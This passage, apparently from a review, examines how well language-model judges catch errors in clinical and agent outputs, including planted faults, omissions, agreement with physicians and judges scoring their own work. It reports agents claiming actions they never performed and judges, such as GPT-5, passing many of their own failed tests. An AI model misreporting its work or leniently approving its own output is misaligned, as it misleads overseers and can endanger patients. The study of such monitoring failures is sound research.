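The result equals the flag rate on the faulty copies minus the flag rate on the originals. It is 1 for a judge that flags every faulty copy and no originals, and 0 for a judge that flags everything. A judge that guesses averages 0.

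*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) applied this measure to judges of a customer-support agent. A run is the record of everything the agent did on one task. Llama 3.1 8B flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 correct ones. Qwen2.5 14B was given only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Some of the planted faults, such as paying a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible, didn't change the reply. The judge still flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, depending on the type of fault. It can't have detected any of the faults, because it received the same text for the faulty run and the correct one, and its paired discrimination was zero.

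When Mohammadi showed Qwen2.5 every step and told it to check each one, it flagged all 200 of those faults and none of the 100 correct runs. Both models date from 2024 and the setting isn't medical, so the detection rates may differ for newer models or clinical plans. The zero detection rate for identical texts would still apply, because no judge, however capable, can tell them apart.

### What the judge can see

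Ghafouri's study, the source of the 87% detection rate cited earlier, used the same design. Two open models, gpt-oss 120B and Qwen3 32B, attempted 315 tasks twice each, such as looking up a result or placing an order. Ghafouri kept only runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program that checks each step against rules, then added scripted runs where correct ones were scarce, mainly for drug orders. Ghafouri made the 416 faulty copies from these 193 correct runs, adding one error of eight possible types to each. Another 60 copies had harmless edits, such as reordered fields, to test whether the judges were reacting to the editing itself. These edits made little difference.

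Six open models from 2025 judged every run at four levels of evidence. The table shows their average results when they were told to examine each step.

| What the judge sees | Discrimination, final answer unchanged by the fault | Discrimination, final answer changed | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and the final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
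| Also what the record system returned | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When given a simpler instruction to assess the run overall, judges that saw only the final answer flagged 56% of the correct runs and again could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. This was true even when the fault changed the answer. An answer with the wrong potassium level looks as plausible as one with the right level, and the judge had nothing to compare it with.

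Showing the judges the patient data that the record system had returned made the largest difference. It raised discrimination by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values, and it cut false alarms from 39% to 7%. With everything visible, including the agent's reasoning, overall discrimination was 0.75. But seeing the reasoning didn't help, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18. Ghafouri doesn't establish why, but a fluent explanation built around a wrong number may make the number look right.

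A judge that scores a clinical plan without the patient's record lacks information it needs, much like a judge that sees only the final answer. The gallbladder plan is dangerous for a patient who takes apixaban but would be fine for one who doesn't, so a judge that sees only the text must either pass it for both patients or reject it for both. Giving the judge the patient's medication list might solve this problem, but using a better model wouldn't.

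The wording of the instruction mattered much less. The version closest to a generic rubric in the study was a clinical safety checklist covering the patient's identity, the evidence, the details of any drug, required checks and whether the task was complete. Compared with the instruction to examine each step, the checklist raised discrimination from 0.81 to 0.83 for faults that left the answer unchanged and from 0.59 to 0.65 for other faults. False alarms stayed at 6%. Misses of the most dangerous faults fell from 6% to 3%, but there were only 12 such faults, so the total across six judges fell from about four misses to two.

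Even these small gains may not come from the checklist. The plain instruction to assess the run overall scored 0.69 on faults that changed the answer, slightly better than the checklist. A developer who wants a better judge should probably give it the right parts of the record before rewriting general safety criteria.

### Which errors get through

Discrimination varies widely between types of error, and the average does not show this. The table compares a majority vote of the six judges with the rule checker and with the benchmark's grader, which has the correct answers.

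| Planted error | Faulty runs | Judges' majority | Rule checker | Benchmark's grader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 100% | 30% | 100% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Action reported but never carried out | 60 | 90% | 100% | 100% |
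| Order contradicts the laboratory result | 60 | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Misreported value | 60 | 35% | 70% | 100% |
| All | 416 | 87% | 71% | 91% |

The grader passed all 38 runs in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it scores only the agent's answers and orders, not what the agent read first. An agent that orders potassium without looking up the patient's level gets full marks if the dose happens to be right, even though skipping that step could be fatal for another patient.

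The judges detected 95% of skipped checks, but they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the correct originals, because paired discrimination for this type, averaged over the six judges, was no higher than 0.74. Some of the detections probably came from a general tendency to flag drug orders.

Medical training didn't make a judge safer. MedGemma 27B, the medical version of Gemma 3 27B, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges missed none. Nine cases are too few to say how often this would happen, but MedGemma was also worse across all the faults, with a discrimination of 0.73 against 0.81 for the general model. A hospital might reasonably expect the medical model to judge better, so it should test that assumption before relying on the model.

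The row for misreported values is the most worrying for logical soundness. For example, a plan might report the patient's kidney function as normal when the record shows it is poor, which could make a one-day break from apixaban look long enough. The judges usually passed runs with misreported values, even though they were given the correct ones.

Ghafouri's judges could notice an error and still pass the work, and Mohammadi saw something similar with promises that the agent had invented, such as telling a customer that it had cancelled a subscription that appeared nowhere in the records. Qwen2.5 missed 41 of 50 such promises even with every step visible. In 11 of those misses, it mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation but found nothing wrong with it.

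### Rules and judges together

The rule checker and the judges missed different faults. The checker has no rule about codes, so it missed every wrong code, while a majority of the judges caught them all. The checker caught every order that contradicted a laboratory result, but the judges missed 15% of those. When a flag from either the checker or a majority of the judges was enough, together they caught 97% of the faults without using the benchmark's answers.

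For seven of the eight types, either the checker or the judges' majority caught every fault. The faults both missed were all misreported values, roughly a dozen of the 60.

The 97% is a good result, but it depends on how Ghafouri built the test. Every correct run had to pass the checker to be included, so the checker couldn't raise a false alarm on any of them. The checker flagged 25% of all 1,260 unedited runs. Many of those were real failures, since the grader rejected more than half of the runs and the checker flagged only 1.5% of the runs that the grader accepted. The checker's rules also closely match the planted faults. They cover patient identity, required checks, doses, reported values and claims of completed actions, all of which appear in the table. An error that nobody anticipated when writing the rules would be much harder to catch.

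The faults were also far more common than they would be in practice. Ghafouri calculates that if 1% of runs were faulty, only a quarter of the strongest judge's warnings would be correct. These figures are consistent with Gemma 3 27B's results, which caught 85% of faults and flagged about 3% of correct runs. Among 10,000 runs with 100 faulty ones, it would flag 85 of the faulty runs and about 256 correct ones. If 5% of runs were faulty, 63% of the warnings would be correct.

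gpt-oss 120B, the judge with the highest detection rate, would do worse. It caught 96% of the faults but flagged 14% of correct runs, so if 1% of runs had faults, only about one warning in 15 would be real. A clinician who reads about 14 false alarms for each real fault may start to skim the warnings.

These tasks were short, each run had only one error, and no clinician reviewed the ratings of harm. The leading closed models, which weren't part of the study, may do better, particularly at comparing reported values with the record.

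### Errors of omission

Most of the planted faults were visible in the plan's text, for example as a wrong number. The fault in the apixaban plan is an omission, so there is no wrong number for the judge to find. Since most of the severe errors that Wu and colleagues found were also omissions, a judge that can't detect omissions will miss most of the severe errors.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested whether model judges notice errors and omissions in clinical notes. Many doctors now use AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the note, and a second model often checks the draft against the transcript. The team wanted pairs of notes that differed by exactly one fact. It couldn't use clinicians' existing notes as the correct versions, because all 98 that it audited differed materially from their transcripts. So it had a model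 list the facts in each transcript, repaired the notes to match, and made copies with one fact removed. This produced 293 pairs with an omission. In another 202 pairs, the faulty copy had something added or altered.

The team scored the judges differently from Ghafouri. It measured the share of pairs in which the judge rates the faulty note below the correct one, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no judge, this score converts exactly to Ghafouri's paired discrimination, with 0.5 equal to 0 and 0.63 equal to 0.26.

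Fox and colleagues used GPT-5.4 as the main judge, with its reasoning turned off to reflect what companies can afford to run on every note. They tested eight designs, varying whether the prompt asked about accuracy alone or also about completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

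None of the eight designs was usable on single notes, without a correct version for comparison. The best design flagged 8.3% of notes with an omission and 6.5% of complete notes. Another flagged 42% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

Fox and colleagues attribute the gap to the fact that an omission leaves no sentence in the note to check. If a note mentions an allergy that the patient doesn't have, the judge can look for it in the transcript. But to notice that a real allergy is missing, the judge has to check for it unprompted, along with everything else the note could have left out. Human reviewers don't seem to have the same imbalance, since physicians in an earlier study of AI-drafted messages caught omissions about as often as other errors.

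Rewording the prompt, taking more votes and letting software search for a better prompt all failed. They mostly made the judge flag more or fewer notes of both kinds. Turning on the model's reasoning raised the score on omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 in a subset of the pairs, but scores on added and altered content rose too, so the gap remained. Gemini 3.1 Pro showed the same pattern in two of the designs, where it scored 0.55 and 0.68 on omissions and about 0.95 on the rest. The study didn't test newer judges.

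### Listing the facts and checking each one

Two methods that replace the open question with a series of closed ones worked better. In the first, one model lists the facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and a second removes weak items and grades how serious each omission would be. GPT-5.4 then checks whether each fact is in the note, and the system raises an alarm if any critical fact is missing.

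The second method puts the procedure into a single prompt that tells the judge to list the important facts and then look for each one. The team had found this prompt using software that searches for better prompts, but it worked only after they turned on the judge's reasoning, which let the model follow the instruction.

| Method | Score on omissions | Score on added or altered content | Notes with an omission flagged | Complete notes flagged |
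|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only, one yes-or-no verdict | 0.50 | 0.88 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Accuracy and completeness, average of eight scores | 0.63 | 0.94 | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Separate check of each fact | 0.80 | 0.66 | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt that lists and checks | 0.67 | 0.98 | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The improvement is large, but even the better method misses nearly two-thirds of the notes with an omission. It catches 59% of omissions graded critical, compared with 40% for the separate checks. The separate checks do show which fact is missing. They are weak on added content, because a note that contains every required fact passes even if it also contains an invented one, so a developer would need another judge to catch inventions.

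A further experiment separated the effect of the list from the effect of checking each item. When the team gave an ordinary judge the list but still asked for one overall score, its result on omissions rose from 0.57 to 0.63. When the judge had to give a separate verdict on each fact, the result was 0.79, so most of the gain came from checking each item.

This is evidence in favour of rubrics, because a rubric with specific criteria makes the judge check specific points, which worked here, instead of answering the open question that failed. But the benefit depends on the judge giving a separate verdict on each criterion. A prompt that shows the judge the whole rubric and asks for a single score could remove most of that benefit.

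Whether omissions are caught also depends on how the judge's verdicts are combined. Each note received about 38 verdicts, and averaging them hid most of the omissions. Complete notes averaged 0.953, and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. In a test on 131 notes with omissions, rejecting notes whose average fell below a cut-off caught 7.6% of them, while rejecting any note judged to be missing a critical fact caught 20.6%. Both methods used the same verdicts and had the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%.

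The results need some caution because the lead author, Sebastian Fox, works at Composo, a company that sells evaluation tools, and the team designed the fact-checking system itself. However, the team released its data and prompts, so others can repeat the tests. Another limitation is that the omissions were artificial. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the single prompt flagged 85% of the notes with a confirmed omission, but also 44% of those in which reviewers had confirmed no error. After the team reset the threshold for these notes, these figures fell to 32% and 5%. A hospital would therefore have to set the threshold using its own documents.

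### From notes to plans

It is much harder to list what a clinical plan should contain than what a note should contain, because the transcript contains everything the note should record. A plan may need an instruction that nobody said in the consultation, such as "stop apixaban on Tuesday evening", which someone has to work out from the drug, the operation and the patient's kidney function. The rates for notes therefore probably overstate how well a model judge would do on plans.

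Once physicians have rated a list of actions for a case, a model seems able to check a plan against that list. Wu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash match each piece of advice to the rated actions and Gemini 3.5 Flash review the matches. On 1,410 labels from three physicians, the models agreed with the physicians at a kappa of 0.80, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The physicians agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.78.

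*IatroBench* shows that a model judge's ratings can depend heavily on such a list. Gemini 3 Flash rated the harm from omissions in chatbot answers with a general rubric, while Claude Opus 4.6 worked through six to eight critical actions that a physician had listed for each case. Both models could also see a reference answer. Opus found some harm from omission in 551 answers, and Gemini gave 477 of those a zero. Two physicians who used Gemini's rubric agreed with Gemini about as closely as they did with each other, or more closely, which suggests that the rubric explains much of the gap. It can't explain all of it, because Opus still rated harm from omissions half a point higher on the four-point scale when both models used the same rubric, compared with 0.91 points higher in the main comparison.

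Judges handle open questions such as "Is the plan safe?" badly. For the gallbladder patient, "Does the plan give the date of the last apixaban dose before surgery?" gives the judge something specific to look for, and the plan clearly fails it. Checking for the date doesn't require understanding why it matters. But whoever writes that criterion has to know that the patient takes apixaban, so the coverage problem returns.

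The patient's medication list could partly serve as a reference for checking plans, as the transcript does for notes. For each drug on the list, a program could have the judge check whether the plan includes an instruction to continue, stop or change it, and when. If a patient took twelve drugs, including apixaban, the judge would check all twelve without anyone having to write a criterion for blood thinners. None of these studies tried this on surgical plans. The method would catch a listed drug that the plan left out, but it wouldn't show that the stated date is right, and it would miss any drug that isn't in the record.

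The rates from the notes give a rough idea of what to expect without such a list. Suppose 200 of 10,000 plans lack an essential step and the single prompt works as well on plans as it did on notes. The prompt would catch about 74 of the 200 incomplete plans and miss about 126, and it would also flag about 600 of the 9,800 complete plans.

The criterion also has to require the detail that matters. In the test on notes, the single prompt flagged 53% of the notes that were missing a fact completely, but only 28% of those that kept a fragment of it. The gallbladder plan's "bleeding control" is such a fragment, and requiring the judge to quote the date and time of the last dose makes that phrase much harder to accept.

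## Agreement with physicians as evidence that a judge is right

Planting errors takes time, so developers usually defend a model judge by reporting that its verdicts agree with physicians' about as often as physicians agree with each other. This is often true, but a judge that misses every dangerous plan can also agree with physicians that often.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose physicians read 1,000 plans and mark 50 as dangerous. One judge passes every plan. Another flags 80, including 40 of the 50 dangerous ones. Both judges agree with the physicians on 950 plans.

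| Judge | Dangerous plans flagged | Safe plans flagged | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Macro F1 | Gwet's AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes every plan | 0 of 50 | 0 of 950 | 95% | 0 | 0.49 | 0.95 |
| Flags 80 plans | 40 of 50 | 40 of 950 | 95% | 0.59 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

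The first judge would agree with the physicians 95% of the time without reading a single plan, so its kappa is zero.

Macro F1 treats the two possible verdicts separately. For the verdict "dangerous", the formula is

F1 = 2 × correct flags ÷ (2 × correct flags + misses + false alarms)

The second judge's F1 score is 80/130, or 0.62, on dangerous plans and 0.97 on safe ones. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, so the rare "dangerous" verdict counts as much as the common "safe" one.

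Gumus reports Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently from kappa, because kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when most verdicts are the same. In this example, however, the judge that misses every dangerous plan comes out slightly ahead on AC1.

Agreement with physicians can be misleading evidence that a judge is right. In a German hospital study, *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026) tested six open-weight models from 2025 as judges of clinical documents. One task was to find errors in letters to cancer patients. The set-up that found the largest share of serious errors, 90%, had the lowest AC1 (a measure of agreement), at 0.52, because it also raised many false alarms. The median AC1 was about 0.84, although some set-ups found far fewer serious errors, as few as 13%. Choosing a judge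 by AC1 alone would therefore have ruled out the set-up that missed the fewest serious errors.

Macro F1 can also stay high when a judge misses dangerous violations, if they are counted together with harmless ones. Physicians marked about 77% of HealthBench's criteria as met, which leaves about 230 violations per 1,000 verdicts. If ten of those violations are dangerous and a judge gets only those ten wrong, its macro F1 is still 0.99.

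### How closely judges match physicians

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1, HealthBench's grader, had a macro F1 of 0.709 against physicians. Macro F1 between physicians ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the conversation's theme.

MedHELM, a set of 121 medical tasks, uses a jury of several models to score answers. The jury's intraclass correlation with clinicians was 0.47, compared with 0.43 between clinicians. This statistic measures how much of the variation in scores comes from differences between the answers rather than between the scorers. Borgohain and Mariathas think the jury's slightly higher correlation probably reflects greater consistency, not better judgement.

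A newer model, Gemini 3 Flash, also agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another, this time in German. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026) collected physicians' verdicts on five models' answers to 3,800 questions. Gemini 3 Flash's kappa with the physicians was 0.694, compared with 0.709 for a physician against the others.

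These results support the usual defence, but a judge can match physicians and still miss many violations. Suppose the physicians and GPT-4.1 each mark 230 of 1,000 criteria as not met. A macro F1 of 0.709 then means that they agree on about 127 of those criteria. GPT-4.1 would find about 55% of the violations that the physicians found, and would flag about 103 criteria that the physicians considered met.

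### How often physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 verdicts that 186 physicians gave on HealthBench answers. Each case paired one answer with one criterion, and usually two physicians judged it. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Differences between physicians explained 2.4% of the variation in their verdicts, and differences between the criteria they were applying explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

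The 81.8% that the statistical model leaves unexplained includes real differences in quality between answers as well as disagreement between physicians, because the model has no term for the answer itself. If physicians agreed perfectly on every answer, but half the answers met each criterion, the model would leave 100% unexplained.

If two physicians each marked 77% of criteria as met at random, they would disagree on about 35% of cases. The real physicians disagreed on 22.5%, which gives a kappa of about 0.36. By this rough estimate, nearly two-thirds of the variation comes from physicians disagreeing about the same answer. The estimate also implies that a second physician would find only about half of the violations that the first one marked, so GPT-4.1's 55% is comparable to a physician's rate.

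A few unusually strict or lenient physicians can't explain the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven outliers, the disagreement rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points. Choosing different criteria wouldn't reduce the disagreement much either, since the criterion explained at most 7% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% when there was no uncertainty and 13.4% when the information was complete but the medicine was uncertain. Two physicians who know the gallbladder patient's kidney function and the hospital's guideline can check whether one day off apixaban is enough. If they have to guess those facts, they may reach different verdicts without either making a mistake.

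Some of the disagreement may also arise because individual physicians are inconsistent in their own judgments. No physician judged the same HealthBench case twice, so this inconsistency can't be measured from the data. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists read the same breast biopsies twice and repeated their diagnosis in only 53% of the cases with atypia, a borderline finding.

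A verdict of "met" often records one physician's reasonable reading, and another physician might have marked the same criterion as not met. This weakens any claim that a rubric score is a fact about the plan. A judge trained or tested to reproduce the first physician's reading will also reproduce its mistakes.

Researchers often leave out cases where clinicians disagree. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), in *MeditronFO*, compared the judge Gemma-4-31B with clinicians on 576 pairs of answers, keeping only pairs on which every clinician had preferred the same answer or called them equal. The judge reached a kappa of 0.583. Excluding split verdicts gives a cleaner reference, but the kappa then measures agreement on the easier cases.

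Agreement can still be very high on a narrow task with clear categories. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* (2026), a judge and physicians agreed 93.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.852, when evaluating answers to patients' questions about surgery. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, also does better on some items than on others. In *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine*, two physicians agreed at a kappa of 0.897 on 197 HealthBench items, and GPT-4.1 matched their final verdict on 189. Checking whether a plan states the date of the last apixaban tablet is probably closer to these tasks than to grading the average HealthBench criterion.

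### Similar agreement, different mistakes

Even if a judge and a physician have the same kappa, their errors may differ in severity. *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification* had eight clinicians and eleven models sort 30 invented patients into three levels of heart risk. Five models equalled or beat the clinicians' pooled kappa of 0.52. But several models, and none of the clinicians, made two-level errors, such as putting a patient from the top level in the bottom one. The models were classifying patients rather than judging plans, but a judge's average could hide the same difference in severity.

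Agreement also varies by criterion, and safety can be the weakest. Gemma-4-31B agreed with clinicians at a kappa of 0.574 to 0.606 on four of the five criteria that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues used, but at only 0.311 on safety. The clinicians' agreement with each other on safety was 0.306, so a developer could truthfully say that the judge agrees with clinicians about as well as they agree with each other. But neither figure is high enough to rely on for one patient. In a separate check of the team's training data, Gemma-4-31B and Gemini 3.6 Flash found only three of six factual errors that a clinician had identified.

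A judge that scores several criteria may not be measuring them separately. *Systematic assessment of text summarization methods for biomedical literature* used a panel of three models to score 80 summaries on coherence, fluency, relevance and consistency. The panel's scores correlated with the experts' at 0.87, above the 0.82 for one expert compared with the others. But its score on one criterion correlated almost as well, at 0.85, with the experts' scores on the other three. This may be partly because good summaries tend to be good in every respect. If SURGENT's judge works similarly, the gallbladder plan may score well on safety mostly because it looks good overall.

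The judge and the physician can also reach the same verdict for different reasons. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked three models whether medical answers left out something important. When a model and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched only 24.6% of the time. In one example about exercise during pregnancy, the clinician flagged a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the model flagged missing warnings about conditions such as pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure.

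Statistics based on verdicts count a judge and a physician as agreeing fully when both reject a plan, even if their reasons differ. The difference matters if an agent revises its plan in response to the judge. Suppose the judge rejects a gallbladder plan because it lacks dietary advice, while a surgeon rejects it because it doesn't mention apixaban. The agent adds the dietary advice, the judge passes the new plan, and the patient still isn't told to stop the drug.

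In DeLucia and colleagues' study, Llama 3.3 70B, OpenBioLLM 70B and GPT-5 Mini were also poor at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The best score was 0.66, where guessing would score 0.5. The HealthBench evidence is weaker than it looks because the reference verdicts came from GPT-4.1 applying physicians' criteria. On the other dataset, where clinicians had marked the omissions themselves, no model scored above 0.56. The study doesn't include newer judges.

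### Agreement between judges

Without physicians' verdicts, a developer may take agreement between several models as a sign that the models are right. Han and Kim (2026) tested a related idea in *Agreement Without Alignment*. They found the criteria on which five judges disagreed most, had Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, clarify the wording, and ran the judges again. The other judges included GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

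On news summaries, the clearer rubric raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure for several raters, but it didn't detectably change their agreement with human experts. On HealthBench, the new wording improved neither kind of agreement.

The newer models didn't clearly improve on GPT-4.1 either. The panel's majority verdict had a macro F1 of 0.619 to 0.689 against HealthBench's physicians, depending on the wording of the rubric, and the official grading prompt did worst. Han and Kim used a smaller sample, excluded ties and set the models' reasoning effort low, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the original 0.709.

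Model judges also agreed with each other more than with clinicians in a Rwandan study. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six Rwandan clinicians and five models used eleven criteria to score answers to community health workers' questions. The average kappa was 0.53 between two models, 0.32 between two clinicians, and 0.22 between a model and a clinician.

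Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the clinicians, matching them on four of the eleven criteria. A match meant that its average score was within 0.2 points of theirs on a five-point scale, so its scores for many individual answers could still have differed from theirs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored too leniently on eight criteria, and GPT-5 scored too harshly on eight. The best weighted jury matched the clinicians on five.

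No model or jury of models matched the clinicians on demographic bias. The models gave nearly every answer a perfect score, while the clinicians saw bias in some. Combining judges can cancel out one model's leniency and another's harshness, but it can't reveal a problem that none of them detects.

HealthBench's team reported that GPT-4.1 matched physicians on all 34 criteria it tested. Williams and colleagues point out that those criteria were specific and judged yes or no, while their own Rwandan rubric used broad criteria scored from 1 to 5. SURGENT's five broad criteria, each worth a range of points, look more like the Rwandan rubric. Williams and colleagues didn't test the models' successors or include Rwandan guidelines in the prompts, either of which might have reduced the gap.

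A fair objection to using clinicians as the standard is that a judge might disagree with a clinician because the judge is right. Without another way to establish the correct answer, an agreement study can't distinguish that case from an error by the judge. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting an error in a plan, because they know what they changed.

### Ranking and screening

Average agreement may be enough for some purposes. A model judge in Rwanda cost at most about $0.12 per answer, compared with $9.17 for a clinician, so a developer could afford to score thousands of answers after every change to the software. Pakull and colleagues accept that a judge with a known bias may still rank versions of a model consistently. Williams and colleagues think juries could reasonably screen out grossly unsuitable models.

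A judge's errors can change rankings, though. When Gumus had a second model regrade the same answers, it agreed with the first on 94% of decisions. Most of the disagreements were about one penalty, for citing an irrelevant source, and those disagreements were enough to change the ranking of the agents.

Screening individual answers for clinicians is harder. Pakull and colleagues suggest that the best judges could flag documents for review, but their best error-finder missed 10% of serious errors (plausible range 5% to 18%). In DeLucia and colleagues' study, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all the answers to catch 90% of the incomplete ones, which saves almost no work.

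A useful screening judge should also be able to pass difficult cases to a person. The physicians in Philipp and colleagues' study declined to give a verdict more often on questions they found difficult. The two strongest model judges never declined, although they could.

SURGENT's planner also uses its judge to rank, but it ranks ten drafts for one patient, so one mistaken verdict can determine which plan the surgeon sees.

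## When the same model writes the plan and scores it

One language model probably wrote all ten of those drafts and then scored them. Shi and colleagues call SURGENT's judge an "LLM-based evaluator" and name no separate model for it. They compared DeepSeek, GPT-4o and Claude as the backbone while keeping "all other configurations identical". The planner also carries out the reflection step, so the model that wrote a plan probably revises it too. If that model lacks accurate information about how long a patient should be off apixaban, its scoring and revision may not correct an error in the plan.

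### Leniency and shared ignorance

A model that scores its own plans can misjudge them in two separate ways. It may show self-preference, a judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, more favourably than it deserves. It may also miss an error because it lacks the knowledge needed to avoid making it.

Suppose the model can recognise that a plan must give a stopping date, but it passes the gallbladder plan without one because "bleeding control throughout" matches its own wording. This is self-preference, and a judge that didn't favour its own wording would mark the omission. Now suppose the model has wrongly learned that patients can take apixaban until the evening before any operation, so it writes this into the plan and then approves it. It would approve the same instruction from any other writer, so it isn't favouring its own work, and hiding the plan's author wouldn't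 change the result.

More wrong plans can pass when the judge shares the writer's gaps in knowledge. Suppose a writer makes an error in 5% of its plans and a judge misses 10% of errors. If the judge's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on its cause, 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of plans are wrong and pass. But if half of the errors come from gaps in knowledge that the judge shares, and it misses all of those and 10% of the rest, 0.025 + 0.025 × 0.10 = 2.75% of plans are wrong and pass.

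We can add self-preference to the same example by assuming the judge misses 20% of the errors it could recognise, instead of 10%. The table shows how many of every 10,000 plans are wrong but pass.

| Judge | Shares none of the writer's gaps | Shares the gaps behind half of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| No self-preference | 50 | 275 |
| Self-preference | 100 | 300 |

If the judge shares the writer's gaps, removing its self-preference lowers the number only from 300 to 275. Removing it could matter more under other assumptions, but it can't help with errors the judge doesn't recognise.

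The developer might also get no warning that the judge would miss 55% of the writer's own errors, because in a test on errors from other sources it would miss only 10%.

### Passing its own failed tests

To measure self-preference, researchers have to know when the judge is wrong, and most medical criteria have no answer key. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) therefore begins with criteria that a program can check. One benchmark contains instructions such as "no commas". Another contains 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and the judge decides whether the code passes each test. Twelve models from 2025 wrote answers and judged their own and each other's.

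A judge that is lenient to everyone isn't showing self-preference, so the team used a ratio:

overestimation ratio = share of its own failed criteria that the judge marks as met ÷ average share for unrelated models

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. These are some of the results on code.

| Judge | Accuracy over all verdicts | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio |
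|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 |
| gpt-oss 120B | 91% | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95% | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77% | 52.3% | 50.9% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge and also the most lopsided. Its own code failed only 337 tests, about 6%, but it marked 128 of those as passed. Its accuracy stayed high because these errors made up only about 2% of its verdicts on its own code. A clinical planner whose drafts are usually safe could likewise judge its own plans with high accuracy while passing many of the unsafe ones.

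The effect was much smaller for simple instructions. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but it had broken only 32 of them, and the plausible range was 0.48 to 2.53.

Two of the three authors work at Sword Health, a digital health company with an interest in how developers evaluate medical AI. None of the models tested is the company's own. The study includes no models from 2026.

### Favouritism or the same misreading?

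GPT-5 writes better code than most of the others, so its mistakes may be subtler. To check this, Pombal and colleagues grouped answers by how hard all twelve judges found them. GPT-5's ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups, although in the easiest group GPT-5 passed none of its own failures. They also compared GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 passed its own code 5 to 12 times as often as the other model's, depending on the model.

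Neither check shows whether GPT-5 is lenient toward its own work or misses its errors for the same reason it made them. If GPT-5 misreads a problem, it writes code for the wrong task and may then judge the code against the same misreading. Another model may fail the same test because of a different mistake, one that GPT-5 can spot. The ratio would then be high even if GPT-5 had no preference for its own work.

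There is some evidence of real favouritism. The team asked the nine open models whether they had written each piece of code. For the models' own code, the combined ratio was 1.88 when they recognised it and 0.72 when they didn't. Pombal and colleagues note that Panickssery and colleagues found a similar link in 2024 with judges that chose between two answers. But a model may also recognise code because it reflects the model's own way of reading the problem, so the link doesn't prove favouritism.

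Whether a judge passes a bad plan out of favouritism or because it misread the plan makes no difference to the patient. It matters to the developer because hiding the plan's author from the judge might reduce favouritism but can't correct a misreading.

### Self-preference on medical criteria

HealthBench has no reference grades for new answers, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority verdict of five judges from different model families. After adjusting for each judge's general strictness, they found that GPT-5 scored its own answers more than 4 points too high on a 100-point scale, and the small Gemma 3 4B scored its own almost 11 points too high. Differences of that size could change a ranking of leading models.

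Some judges showed no clear bias toward their own output, or were stricter with it. Llama 4 Maverick passed 17% of the criteria that its own output had failed, but 24% of those that unrelated models had failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratio was 0.93, and its plausible range included 1. The ratio for gpt-oss 120B was exactly 1.00, but it rose to 1.26 when the team left that model's family out of the panel that supplied the reference verdicts. An error that most of the panel makes counts as correct, so this comparison can't reveal ignorance that the panel members share.

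Self-preference was slightly stronger on negative criteria, which penalise dangerous advice. Judging its own answer raised a model's odds of giving an undeserved pass by about 8% more on these criteria than on positive ones. For criteria about sending patients to emergency care, it roughly doubled the odds compared with criteria on no particular theme, although the plausible range is wide (1.2 to 3.9 times).

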